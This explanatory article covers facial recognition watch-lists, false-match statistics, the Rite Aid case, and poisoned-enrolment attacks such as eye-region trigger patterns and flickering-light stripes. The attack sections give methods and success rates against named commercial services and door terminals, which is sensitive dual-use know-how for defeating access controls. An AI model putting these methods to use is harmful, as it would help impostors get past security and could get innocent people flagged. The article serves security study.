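# Poisoned reference images in facial recognition: how an accessory could make a watch-list match the wrong person

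## How a face is matched against a watch-list

Facial recognition software estimates whether two pictures of faces show the same person. Police forces, shops and stadiums use it to run watch-lists, which are lists of people to look for among everyone who passes a camera. The operator supplies at least one reference picture of each listed person, and the software compares every passing face with all of these pictures. If a face is similar enough to one of them, the software alerts staff.

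A watch-list system depends on its reference pictures and on the pictures used to train its software to tell faces apart. Someone who tampers with either set may be able to make the system match strangers to a listed person because they all wear the same glasses, hat or patch. This section first follows one face through a system that nobody has tampered with, to make the attack easier to understand.

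### From camera frame to alert

When a woman walks past a camera at the entrance to a railway station, the frame that shows her is the probe, the picture that the system will search for. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on complete facial recognition systems, describes the usual stages. A neural network called the detector finds each face in the frame and returns a box around it and the positions of a few landmarks, such as the eyes. Alignment then uses the landmarks to rotate, scale and crop the face so that the eyes fall in the same place in every picture. In the study, the result is a square of 112 by 112 pixels. The pipeline also includes a liveness check, which tests whether the camera sees a real face rather than a photograph, screen or mask.

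The feature extractor, a neural network, then turns the aligned picture into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in this set-up). The individual numbers don't correspond to everyday features such as the length of a nose. Training has moved the embeddings of one person's pictures close together and those of different people apart, so faces can be compared by how close their embeddings are.

The system has already done the same with the reference pictures. Adding a person's picture is called enrolment, and the stored results form the gallery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of this software. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes a gallery entry as a template, NIST's word for an embedding, plus attached information such as a name or the place and date of the photograph. When the woman walks past, the software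 therefore compares her embedding with the stored embeddings, without going back to the photographs.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers when one treats them as arrows from a common origin. For embeddings a and b with K numbers each:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_K b_K) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If each face had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

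Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, write the matching rule as a set:

A = { id : cos(f(x), y_id) > δ, for y_id in D }

In this formula, x is the aligned probe, f the feature extractor, D the gallery, y_id the embedding stored for one identity and δ the threshold. The system reports every entry whose score exceeds the threshold, so the set A may contain nobody, one person or several. The rule does not check whether an entry accurately represents the person it names, so an entry whose embedding is close to those of other people's faces will match those people.

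The operator chooses the threshold. Raising it reduces false matches, in which pictures of two different people score above the threshold, but also causes the system to miss more of the people on the list. NIST cautions that developers use different scales (some run from 0 to 1, others from 300 to 10,000), so a threshold set for one product cannot be carried over to another, or often even to the next version of the same product. It also cautions that a score is not a probability, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the two pictures have a 90% chance of showing the same person.

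Police also use facial recognition without a threshold. A detective with a still from a crime scene may ask for the eight most similar faces in a gallery, whatever their scores, and then compare them by eye. In his talk *Face Recognition* (2026), the NIST scientist Patrick Grother points out that software set up this way has a false alarm rate of 100% when the person is not in the gallery, since it always returns somebody. A live watch-list therefore needs a threshold that nearly all passers-by score below.

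### One comparison or thousands

When someone unlocks a phone with their face, the software compares the new picture only with the owner's stored embedding. This is one-to-one verification. A door works the same way if the visitor first presents a card, because the card determines which entry to check. A watch-list requires one-to-many identification. The woman at the station has not claimed an identity, so the system must compare her with everyone on the list. NIST explains that the software must give every entry a low score to get her case right. A single high score is enough to trigger an alert.

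A door that opens for any enrolled face, without a card, also runs a one-to-many search, so it is technically close to a watch-list. NIST names access control and aircraft boarding as uses for such searches with a threshold. But a false match at the door lets a stranger in, whereas a false match on a watch-list may get an innocent person thrown out or detained.

### Why the network can recognise strangers

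The woman at the station was almost certainly not in the pictures used to train the feature extractor, and the people on the watch-list need not have been either. An older design could not have recognised people missing from its training pictures, because it could only choose among a fixed set of names, with one output per person. Adding a name meant training the network again.

Current systems learn distances between pictures of faces. During training, the network receives pictures labelled by person, and a formula called a loss function penalises it when pictures of the same person lie too far apart or pictures of different people too close. The version that Le Roux and colleagues describe as standard is a "large margin" loss, which roughly requires each picture to lie nearer to its own person than to anyone else by a set margin. When the training data contains a great many people, the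 network can best meet this requirement by learning differences that separate faces in general, including faces it has never processed. Developers therefore test the network on people who do not appear in the training data, a condition known as open-set recognition.

The operator needs only one picture to add a suspect to the gallery and doesn't have to retrain the network.

### Two sets of pictures to poison

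It also means that an attacker can target two sets of pictures, the training pictures that shape the network and the gallery pictures that the finished network compares new faces against.

A poisoned training image is planted in the training data to teach the network a hidden response to a trigger, which is an object or pattern such as a particular pair of glasses. This hidden response is called a backdoor. Without the trigger, the network still tells faces apart more or less as it should, so an ordinary accuracy test can miss the backdoor. Attackers have an opportunity to plant one because, as Le Roux and colleagues note, developers commonly rely on outside suppliers for data and for the training itself.

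An attacker can poison the gallery by adding a doctored or disguised reference picture, without altering the network. The feature extractor works normally but turns the picture into an embedding close to those of people it should not match. Chen and colleagues studied this attack by having an insider enrol while wearing a trigger designed for the purpose, after which other people wearing the same trigger could match the insider's entry. They too call their method a backdoor attack. Le Roux and colleagues instead classify it as an adversarial example, an input designed to mislead a benign network. Their label is more useful here because it reserves "backdoor" for something the network has learned.

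An attack can combine poisoned training data with a poisoned reference image. In an all-to-one attack, the attacker first poisons the training data so that the network responds to the trigger, and an accomplice then enrols while wearing it. Anyone who later wears the trigger matches the accomplice's entry. An operator who finds a poisoned entry can delete it, but this does not remove a backdoor from the network, and the same network may be running at every other site that bought the product.

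### How many false alerts to expect

Even with an untampered watch-list, a system raises false alerts, which are alarms for people who are not the listed person. The number of false alerts depends heavily on how many comparisons the system makes. If a watch-list has 10,000 entries and 50,000 people pass the camera in a day, none of them on the list, the system makes 10,000 × 50,000 = 500 million comparisons. With a false match rate of one in 100 million per comparison, about 5 false alerts are expected. With a rate of one in a million, about 500 are expected.

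One in a million sounds strict, and for a phone it is. Apple claims roughly that rate for Face ID, as Grother notes, and it is also the default setting in NIST's one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. But a phone makes one comparison at a time. On the watch-list, each passer-by faces 10,000 of them, and the chance of at least one false match is

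1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1 in 100. NIST calls this second quantity the false positive identification rate: the share of searches for people outside the gallery that nevertheless return somebody.

The chance that an alert is correct depends just as much on how many listed people walk past. Suppose five do, and the system catches them all. At the stricter rate, about half of the day's ten alerts are correct. At one in a million, there are some 500 false alerts alongside the same five correct ones, so an alert has about a 1% chance of being right.

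These calculations assume that every comparison has the same risk of a false match and that the comparisons are independent, so one false match makes another neither more nor less likely. The average of 5 depends only on the first assumption. Independence is also needed to work out the risk for a single passer-by from that average, or to say that the count would be between one and nine on about 96 days in 100.

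Neither assumption holds exactly. Identical twins and siblings produce high scores when compared with each other. False match rates also differ between groups of people. For one algorithm that Grother shows, at a fixed threshold, the rate among men aged 20 to 35 from the same part of the world ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. In NIST's one-to-many data, one algorithm returned false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for European women. Part of that gap arose because the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which created more chances for a false match. Most of it must come from the algorithm, since another algorithm's rates on the same gallery stayed within a factor of three.

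A trigger makes false matches far less independent. If 100 of the 50,000 passers-by wear it and the attack works every time, the system raises 100 extra false alerts that day, all for the same listed person. The vendor's false match rate would not reflect these alerts because it was measured on ordinary faces.

### Accuracy in 2026

NIST's current programme is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), part of what used to be the Face Recognition Vendor Test. In March 2026 the Japanese company NEC (2026) announced first place in the one-to-many test, with an error rate of 0.06% on still images of 12 million people. CIOL's *NEC Face Recognition Ranks First in NIST Accuracy Testing*, on the company's 2025 result of 0.07%, explains that the figure is a false negative rate measured on police mugshots: the share of searches that fail to find someone who is in the gallery. NIST holds the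 false positive identification rate at 0.003 when it compares these miss rates, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. So the software misses about 6 in 10,000 people who are in the gallery, at a setting where it wrongly returns a match for 3 in 1,000 people who are not.

The top rankings have changed since. In August IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, said it now ranked first in all the mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million identities, though it gave no error rate. Singal (2026) reported the same month, in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, that the gaps between vendors were narrowing. By mid-September TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, had also climbed the leaderboard, according to Singal (2026) in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*.

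Dividing 0.003 by 12 million gives a rough false match rate of one in 4 billion per comparison. At that rate, the station in the example would see one false alert about every eight days. This is unrealistic in practice because mugshots show people who face the camera in decent light, while passers-by turn their heads, stand far away or wear sunglasses and masks. An installed system may also be years behind those on the leaderboard. In Grother's example, algorithms from 2024 and 2025 strongly matched two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them.

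The tests also use galleries that nobody has deliberately poisoned with pictures designed to match strangers. The galleries do contain clerical errors, and Grother attributes some of the high scores between supposedly different people in the 12-million mugshot gallery to one person being filed under two identities. In June 2026 he summarised the state of the art by saying that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if several conditions hold, including that the image "is not manipulated". NIST evaluates the detection of blended and otherwise subversive photographs in a separate programme, so a vendor's place on the one-to-many leaderboard is not evidence of how its software would handle a poisoned entry in the gallery.

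## How accessories and poor pictures cause false matches without any attack

Sunglasses, face masks and blurred photographs cause errors even in systems that nobody has tampered with. These errors include missed matches, in which a listed person scores below the threshold and triggers no alert, and false matches between strangers.

A covered face can cause missed matches or false matches, depending largely on whether it is covered in one picture or both. If only the passer-by wears sunglasses, the result is mostly missed matches. When the watch-list picture and the camera image show a similar covering, similarity scores between different people tend to rise, making false matches more likely. An attacker who enrols a picture with a trigger would be exploiting this effect.

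### Sunglasses on the passer-by

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, measured what happens when only the probe shows sunglasses. They took 15,088 good-quality photographs of 575 women and 687 men, all identified as Caucasian, and used a commercial app to add dark sunglasses to every photograph. Each person's newest photograph served as the probe, and the older ones, about 11 per person, went into the gallery. They tested men and women separately, with 575 people in each group. They used two feature extractors, ArcFace and AdaFace, which had the same architecture and training pictures but different loss functions.

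For each probe they recorded two scores. The mated score is the highest similarity to any gallery picture of the same person, and the non-mated score is the highest similarity to a picture of anyone else. To express how far sunglasses shifted these scores, they used a statistic called d-prime, which divides the distance between two averages by the typical spread of the scores:

d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

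Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores without and with sunglasses, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. With AdaFace, the mated scores shifted by 2.67 for women and 2.83 for men, while the non-mated scores shifted by only 0.30 and 0.44. Sunglasses on the probe therefore mainly lower a person's similarity to their own gallery pictures, which causes more missed matches on a watch-list with a fixed threshold.

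Strong blur shifted the mated scores about as much as sunglasses did, and so did shrinking the face to 37 by 37 pixels. Tian and colleagues chose these levels of blur and resolution because they matched the effect of sunglasses, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. That is still useful, because a photograph of someone in sunglasses can look sharp to the person who submits it for a search. Real sunglasses may have a larger effect than those added by the app. In one example, a photograph with real sunglasses scored 0.773 against the original, while the app's version scored 0.819.

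The researchers also counted how often a stranger's picture outscored every picture of the right person:

| Change to the probe | Women, AdaFace | Men, AdaFace | Women, ArcFace | Men, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses | 0.52% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blur | 0.17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Low resolution | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses and blur | 4.52% | 1.57% | 3.65% | 0.87% |
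| Sunglasses and low resolution | 3.30% | 0.87% | 3.65% | 0.70% |

With AdaFace, sunglasses alone made a stranger the top match for 3 of the 575 women, and sunglasses and blur together did so for 26. Pictures from surveillance cameras often have both problems, and a larger gallery would contain more strangers who could be the top match.

These errors differ from false alerts on a watch-list. Everyone in the test was in the gallery and there was no threshold, so a stranger could come first just because the right person's score had dropped. In *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches*, King (2023) searched for his own face in a gallery that did not contain him. The best score was 0.34 with one photograph and 0.37 with another, and he regards a score above 0.7 as a likely match. The search still returned strangers because it had no threshold, but a watch-list with a threshold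 of 0.7 would have raised no alert.

### Sunglasses in the gallery as well

Tian and colleagues then tried to recover the lost accuracy by adding sunglasses to the gallery pictures too, without retraining the networks. They measured accuracy by the gap between each probe's mated and non-mated scores. Adding sunglasses to every gallery picture recovered at most about 38% of the loss, for men with ArcFace, and 28% or 29% for women, depending on the network. Adding them to only one picture per person recovered between 10% and 16%.

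False matches on a watch-list can become more common at a fixed threshold even when the gap between mated and non-mated scores widens. The sunglasses in the gallery shifted the mated scores by 1.32 for women and 1.62 for men, in units of d′, and the non-mated scores by 1.66 and 1.84. The statistic gives the size of a shift but not its direction. If both sets of scores rose, as expected when every picture gains a dark band across the eyes, strangers' scores would have moved closer to the threshold too.

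Part of the weakness comes from the training data. Tian and colleagues estimated that only about 116,000 of the 4 million pictures in WebFace4M, a widely used training set, show dark sunglasses. In a smaller set of 500,000 pictures, they raised the share with sunglasses from zero to 23% and retrained the network. The rate at which a stranger was the top match fell by 43% among women, and these errors disappeared among men. Computer-generated pictures of people in sunglasses reduced the rate among women even more, by 57%.

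### Face masks in one picture or both

The clearest figures on false matches come from NIST's tests of facial recognition on masked faces during the COVID-19 pandemic. For *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) drew masks digitally on photographs from US immigration applications and border crossings. By the time of the report, NIST had run 152 algorithms on 6.2 million images.

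Masks caused many more missed matches when they appeared only in the probe image. At a threshold that accepted no more than one stranger in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms failed to recognise about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% of people with the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face. False matches became slightly rarer in most cases, usually by less than a factor of two.

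When both pictures showed masks, most algorithms had a false match rate 10 to 100 times higher than when only the probe showed a mask or neither picture did, at the same threshold. A setting that would normally accept one stranger in 100,000 would then accept between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Many algorithms also missed fewer genuine matches than when only the probe showed a mask, so an operator who looked only at missed matches might mistake the change for an improvement. In NIST's example, a stranger is far more likely to unlock a phone if the owner's stored picture shows a mask.

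Two algorithms, from Idemia and the Chinese company Pensees, kept nearly the same false match rate whichever pictures had masks. Ngan and colleagues suggest that software could achieve this by first detecting whether a face has a mask, then comparing only the area around the eyes if either picture shows one. The large increase in false matches therefore came from how most software handled masks in 2020, and developers could avoid it.

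NIST tested only one-to-one comparisons of people who were mostly looking at the camera, but expected the results to give a rough indication for one-to-many searches. In the station example, with a false match rate of one in a million, 50,000 passers-by produce an average of 0.05 false alerts a day against any single entry. If the entry showed a mask and every passer-by wore one, the average would rise to between 0.5 and 5, which is serious if it affects many entries. But an attacker would want an accessory that lifts nearly all its wearers above the threshold, and an ordinary mask lifts very few.

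### The eyes and nose matter most

Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the face keep strangers apart. They drew 1,000 pairs of pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with two different people in each pair. They then hid the same region in both pictures and computed the similarity with MobileFace, a small feature extractor:

s = cos( f(x₁ · (1 − m)), f(x₂ · (1 − m)) )

In this formula, x₁ and x₂ are the two pictures and f is the feature extractor. The mask m is 1 in the hidden region and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by 1 − m blanks out only that region. Because the pictures show different people, any rise in s brings the pair closer to a false match.

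Hiding the eyes and nose raised the similarity far more than hiding the mouth or a cheek. Chen and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a small part of the face to distinguish people. They argue that without that part, a face resembles an "average face" and can match any other face that lacks distinguishing features.

The test cannot rule out another explanation. Blanking out a region removes features that distinguish two people, but it also adds the same blank shape to both pictures, and the network may respond to that shape. An attacker could use both effects, since an accessory over the eyes hides the wearer's features and puts the same pattern in their place. The test used only one network and one set of photographs, so the ranking of regions may differ in commercial products.

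NIST also found that covering the nose matters, although these results concern missed matches. For the median algorithm submitted after mid-March 2020, a mask worn below the nose in the probe image multiplied missed matches by about 6, a mask in the usual position by about 20, and one that reached almost to the eyes by about 30.

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 80 volunteers about their everyday experience of facial recognition. Of the 73 who had used it, 35 said a system had mistaken them for someone else, and 59 said a system had failed to recognise them. The volunteers answered from memory and were not asked how often they had used these systems, so the survey is weak evidence of error rates, but it suggests that users experience both kinds of error without any attack.

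### Glasses and beards

Ordinary glasses are a more realistic accessory for a passer-by than a blank rectangle, but there is less evidence about them. Ngan and colleagues did not test them. Grother (2021), in *NIST Quality Evaluations*, listed false positives from glasses as one reason to test software that detects glasses, but did not give a rate.

Beards offer a rough comparison, since strangers can share them much as they can share a style of glasses. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) reports false match rates for men in four demographic groups, using ArcFace and another network, MagFace. False matches were 1.5 to 2.5 times as common when both men had a beard on the chin as when one had such a beard and the other was clean-shaven.

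Part of this difference arises because a beard on only one of two faces makes strangers easier to tell apart. Pairs of bearded men had at most about twice as many false matches as pairs of clean-shaven men, and in one group ArcFace confused clean-shaven men slightly more often. A shared beard has a much weaker effect than a shared face mask, but the effect is still large enough that *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (2024) uses it to build a difficult test. The test pairs pictures of different men who both have full beards, and pictures of the same man with and without one.

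### Why poor pictures match each other

Two bad photographs can match even when they have no accessory in common. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, studied how an embedding changes as a picture gets worse. They had expected it to drift towards the boundary between that person and similar-looking people, which would have left bad pictures of very different people far apart.

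The embeddings of unrecognisable faces clustered together. In one experiment, researchers took 10,000 training pictures and damaged a tenth of them with blur, low resolution, rotation or an obstruction. An algorithm then grouped all the pictures by how close their embeddings were. One group was more than 100 times as large as any other, and it consisted of unrecognisable faces. A similar group appeared in a large collection of faces from ordinary photographs with no added damage.

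The pictures in these groups did not look alike. Some were blurred, some were dark, and some had part of the face covered. With most kinds of images, blurred pictures tend to form one group and dark pictures another. Deng and colleagues suspect that faces differ because telling them apart depends on fine details, and any damage that removes those details has much the same effect. The network was also trained mostly on recognisable faces, so it had not learned to separate such pictures.

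This explains both kinds of error. The embedding of a poor picture of a listed person is far from those of that person's good pictures, which leads to missed matches, and close to those of other people's poor pictures, which leads to false matches. The same thing happens at very low resolution. In *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023) found that some of the hardest faces to recognise lie close to the unrecognisable group.

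Deng and colleagues scored each picture by its distance from the group's centre, and treated a comparison as uncertain if either picture was too close. Counting all uncertain comparisons as non-matches cut the rate of missed matches by 58% in one benchmark, with the false match rate held at one in 100,000. In gallery searches, their basic method checks only the probe and assumes that most gallery pictures are recognisable.

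Grother attributes most false matches in NIST's tests to real resemblance between two people rather than to poor pictures. Such resemblance can produce a high score even when both photographs are excellent. His examples of other causes are overexposure and similar facial hair. The proportions are likely to be different for a watch-list built from security camera frames.

### Rite Aid's watch-list

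The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran such a watch-list. It used facial recognition between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took the company to court. The details that follow are allegations from the FTC's complaint (2023), though many rest on Rite Aid's own records.

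Rite Aid enrolled at least tens of thousands of people and told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Many pictures came from security cameras or employees' phones, and some were photographs of driving licences or video screens. The company's policy required even lighting, a neutral expression and no glasses, but staff regularly enrolled pictures that were blurred or badly lit, or that showed people in hats or glasses. One employee told the vendor that most of the pictures from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night.

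Staff at a store in the Bronx, New York, uploaded one picture to the watch list on 16 May 2020. By July it had generated more than 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of all the chain's alerts during that time. Over 99% of them came from stores in or near Los Angeles, across the country. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the alerts, and they marked every one of those as a bad match.

Another entry generated more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores, a majority of those with facial recognition, in cities from Seattle to Philadelphia. An executive also told the vendor that a picture uploaded earlier the same day had caused "dozens of false alerts". That entry included an instruction to contact the police.

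The FTC does not say in its complaint what was wrong with each picture, so readers cannot tell how many of these alerts were due to blur, lighting or accessories. The Bronx alerts are especially hard to explain, because a picture that resembled poor pictures in general should have matched people in New York as well, unless the cameras or customers in Los Angeles were different in some way. The 900 alerts across the country fit better with an entry that matched many different people. Readers cannot calculate an error rate for either case, because the FTC does not state how many customers passed the cameras.

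The problem went beyond these entries. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system generated over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. Over 2,000 alerts came so soon after a distant alert for the same entry that one person could hardly have caused both. Staff acted on some of the false matches. They asked customers to leave because of the entry with 900 alerts, and they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of another match. They also called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

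The FTC's action led to a five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition. In its complaint, the FTC did not suggest that anyone had planted a picture on purpose. But Rite Aid kept entries active after they had produced large numbers of false alerts, and its staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of all alerts, so a poisoned entry would have been hard to tell from an ordinary bad photograph.

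## How one doctored enrolment picture can match many people

Rite Aid's staff apparently created entries by accident that matched large numbers of people. An attacker can create such an entry deliberately by tampering with a single reference picture, without altering the network or its training data. Chen and colleagues call their enrolment attack the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA). Its trigger is a computed pattern worn over the eyes, first by the insider and later by everyone else.

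The paper's example is a university that uses facial recognition at its doors. A student registers a disguised face and sells copies of the pattern, and every buyer can enter under the student's name. The student needs only the ordinary right to submit a picture. The buyers can be anyone, and the student doesn't need their photographs to compute the pattern.

### The same pattern in both pictures

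If x is a picture of a face, p the pattern and m a mask that is 1 where the pattern covers the face and 0 elsewhere, a picture of that person wearing the pattern is

x ⊕ p = x · (1 − m) + p · m

The attacker collects pictures x₁, …, xₙ of unrelated people, who stand in for the future wearers. A computer then searches for the pattern that maximises the average similarity between these people and the insider, x_v, when all of them wear it:

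S(p) = (1/n) Σ cos( f(x_i ⊕ p), f(x_v ⊕ p) )

As before, f is the feature extractor. Chen and colleagues compared this with an older kind of attack, in which the gallery holds an ordinary photograph of the insider and only the impostors wear the pattern:

B(p) = (1/n) Σ cos( f(x_i ⊕ p), f(x_v) )

The formulas differ only in the last term, but S is much easier to raise than B. A simplified calculation helps explain why. Suppose the embedding of anyone who wears the pattern has a shared part of length a, which comes from the pattern, and a personal part of length b, which comes from the rest of the face. If a² + b² = 1 and the personal parts of different people are unrelated, any two wearers have a similarity of a². They match at a threshold of 0.35 once a exceeds 0.59, and at 0.7 once a exceeds 0.84. The direction of the shared part doesn't matter, because it is the same in both pictures.

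If the enrolment photograph is unaltered, the pattern has to move every wearer's embedding towards the fixed embedding of one particular face. Each network arranges faces differently, so a pattern computed on one network may push wearers in the wrong direction on another. If the enrolment photograph also contains the pattern, the pattern only has to produce a strong response in the new network, because that response affects both of the embeddings being compared.

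Chen and colleagues similarly explain that the pattern replaces the features that distinguish people, while older attacks have to find a compromise between many different faces. They had found in an earlier test that hiding the eyes and nose makes different people look alike to a network. When they tried patterns on different parts of the face, the eye region gave the highest success rate, with an average similarity above 0.8.

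### Results on six research networks

To measure the attack, the researchers used 50 face pictures to compute patterns for five insiders on one network, MobileFace. They added the patterns to 500 pictures of other people and counted a match if the similarity reached 0.35. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that matched.

Every attempt succeeded on MobileFace itself. The more interesting results come from five other networks, which played no part in computing the pattern. Four collections of photographs supplied both the pictures for computing patterns and the test pictures, which gives 20 results for each source collection:

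| Enrolment picture | Source of the 50 pictures | Lowest success rate | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pattern | CelebA-HQ | 92.2% | 98.4% | 99.98% |
| With pattern | AgeDB | 81.9% | 93.7% | 99.98% |
| With pattern | CALFW | 63.1% | 83.2% | 95.6% |
| With pattern | LFW | 51.9% | 73.6% | 86.3% |
| Ordinary photograph | CelebA-HQ | 0.2% | 35.5% | 85.5% |

The older attack, shown in the last row, had success rates between 82% and 97% on MobileFace but much lower rates on the other networks. In the most extreme case, a network called ShuffleNetV1 matched 0.2% of the wearers to the ordinary photograph and 97.8% to the patterned one.

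Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between the first four rows to picture quality, which is highest in CelebA-HQ. An attacker can easily collect good photographs of celebrities, so the first row is probably the best guide to what a capable attacker could do. The number of pictures mattered less. Even a pattern computed from one picture succeeded more than 90% of the time on most networks.

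Four of the five networks had learned from the same large collection of celebrity pictures as MobileFace, which may have helped the pattern to transfer. But for every source of pictures, the pattern's average success rate was highest against the fifth network, which was trained on a different collection called CASIA. That counts against shared training data as the explanation, unless the fifth network was weaker than the others.

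A threshold of 0.35 is stricter than the usual settings for these networks, which range from 0.22 to 0.33, but it is far too loose for a watch-list. In some of the tests, about 1.5% of ordinary faces matched without any pattern. The station in the earlier example would need that rate to be one in a million or lower. But the attack also works at much stricter thresholds. With CelebA-HQ pictures, its success rate stayed near 100% on most networks until the threshold approached 0.7.

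### Commercial services and door terminals

Outsiders cannot inspect how commercial products work, so research networks are easier to attack. Chen and colleagues therefore computed patterns on research networks and tried them on five commercial services, using each vendor's threshold. In the digital test, they used software to add the pattern to 500 celebrity pictures, and counted an attempt as a failure if the service found no face.

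They then recruited ten volunteers. Five acted as insiders, each with a different pattern, and the other five wore printed copies of every pattern, which made 25 pairs. The researchers ran this test once with enrolment pictures that had the pattern added by software, and once with photographs of the insiders wearing it.

| Service | Threshold | Average score, digital test | Digital success rate | Worn pattern, software enrolment | Worn pattern, photographed enrolment |
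|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 0.80 | 0.98 | 100% | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 0.62 | 0.89 | 100% | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 0.61 | 0.75 | 99.60% | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 0.40 | 0.40 | 42.66% | 6 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Huawei | 0.93 | 0.90 | 18.55% | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

Against ArcSoft and Face++, the attack worked about as well on real faces as it did in software, but against Alibaba it worked considerably less well. The sample is small, and the 25 results are not independent because each volunteer took part in five pairs. One person whose face suits the attack badly could account for five failures.

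Chen and colleagues suggest that Huawei and Tencent may use detection methods or more robust networks. The thresholds may also explain part of the difference. In the digital test, Huawei's average score was just below its threshold, and Tencent's was equal to its own. With photographed enrolment pictures, Huawei's average rose to 0.91, yet only two pairs passed. The pattern may have produced high scores on Huawei's service too, and a slightly lower threshold might have let many more attempts through.

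The vendors claim false match rates below 0.1%, which may be enough for comparing one visitor with one stored picture. On a watch-list of 10,000 entries, a rate of 0.1% would raise an alert for almost everyone, so the operator would have to set a stricter threshold than some of these products use. The experiment does not show how often the attack would succeed at such a threshold, although ArcSoft's average score of 0.98 against a threshold of 0.80 suggests that the attack clears some products' thresholds by a wide margin.

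The researchers also tested three access terminals, devices that recognise people at a door. All three had liveness checks, and each wearer could adjust the pattern and try up to three times. An attempt succeeded only if the terminal identified the wearer as the insider whose pattern they wore.

| Terminal | Pattern only | Pattern and face mask |
|---|---|---|
| D-1 | 13 of 25, printed as 42% | 25 of 25 |
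| D-2 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| D-3 | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The paper gives D-1's result as both 13 of 25 pairs and 42%, but 13 of 25 is 52%. The count is more plausible, since 42% of 25 would be 10.5 pairs. The makers of D-1, D-2 and D-3 also differ between the main text, which lists them as SenseTime, Hikvision and MoreDian, and the appendix, which lists them as Hikvision, MoreDian and SenseTime, so readers cannot tell which company's terminal accepted all 25 pairs and which accepted five.

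All the makers claim that their terminals can recognise people in masks. Chen and colleagues argue that this helps the attacker, because the mask hides most of the face that the pattern leaves visible and the terminal has little but the pattern to compare. If a terminal responds to a mask by comparing only the area around the eyes, as NIST suggested during the pandemic, it would be relying on the part that the pattern covers. The paper does not report how often people wearing masks without the pattern matched the same entries, so it is unclear how much of the perfect score with masks comes from the pattern and how much from the terminals' looser treatment of masked faces.

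Chen and colleagues also simulated changes in light and camera angle by editing photographs. The attack's success rate against ArcSoft stayed above 85% throughout. The researchers reported their findings to the vendors, whose current products may respond differently. No independent team appears to have repeated the tests on these services and terminals, so the evidence that the attack works on commercial products comes from one research group's tests with a few volunteers.

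### A trigger in the lighting

The trigger can also be a room's lighting rather than something people wear. In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) used LED lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many phone cameras and webcams record a picture line by line, so the flicker appears as stripes across the face. If someone registers under such a lamp, the stored picture contains the stripes. An attacker who later stands under a similar lamp will have the same stripes in their picture and may match the entry.

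FIBA needs an insider who agrees to wear a pattern, but in this attack the person who enrols can be an unsuspecting victim. In the physical tests, the victims still matched their own entries every time under normal light, so they would have had no reason to suspect anything.

In the tests the researchers call face recognition, they retrained the network with striped pictures, so those results belong with attacks on training data. The tests they call face verification compared two pictures using an existing network or service, without retraining it. The researchers added coloured stripes with software, set the threshold to accept one ordinary stranger in 1,000 and allowed three tries. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on a network called SphereFace and 88% and 85% of the time on two commercial systems. Stripes without colour succeeded 34%, 17% and 65% of the time on the same three systems.

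Real lamps were much less effective. In tests with five participants and two phones, between one and four of the ten pairs of people matched, a success rate of 10% to 40%. None matched under ordinary light. Li and colleagues suspect that camera noise and small differences in the position and brightness of the stripes caused the drop. The lamp stood about half a metre from the phone in these tests. In a further test with one phone and SphereFace, the success rate was 20% at one metre and zero at 1.5 metres.

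A camera that watches a crowd is usually farther from any lamp than that. The researchers think stronger lamps could overcome this problem, in which case everyone who walked through the light would carry the trigger without knowing it. Flicker at mains frequency also had a fairly high success rate in the simulations, so ordinary fluorescent lamps might cause some false matches by accident if the camera does not correct for their flicker.

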